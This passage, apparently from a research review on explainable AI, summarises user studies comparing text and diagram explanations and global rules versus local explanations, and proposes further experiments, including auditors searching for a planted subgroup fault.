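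Armgaan and colleagues asked 60 people to choose between two versions of the same explanation, one in words and one as a picture of part of the network. Each person made five choices, and people chose the text in 200 of the 300. The preference was smallest, at 36 to 24 and not statistically significant, for a question with a deliberately small and simple picture. This is decent evidence that people prefer text to a crowded diagram. The study didn't test whether they understood the text better, and it didn't compare global explanations with local ones.

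### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these experiments gave some participants if-then rules for subgroups and others local explanations, then scored both on predicting the same model. *Incremental XAI* comes closest, but it used price formulas instead of rules and had only two subgroups. The advantage it found for subgroup explanations on unusual houses may not extend to a summary with twenty rules.

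A better test would score exceptions, such as the 10 approved members of group A, separately. Local explanations might do better for those 10 and worse for everyone else, which a single average would not show.

Xuan and colleagues showed that readers wrongly apply the explanation of one applicant's result to other applicants. People who read a global summary such as "the model rejects group A" may make the opposite mistake and feel certain about an individual member of the group. These studies didn't test that, but researchers could do so by also asking readers of global summaries questions whose correct answer is "cannot tell".

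For auditors, the most useful experiment would plant a known fault that affects only one subgroup. One team would look for it with rules, another with a selection of local explanations, and a third with both. Each team should have the same amount of time, because one argument for rules is that they save auditors time.
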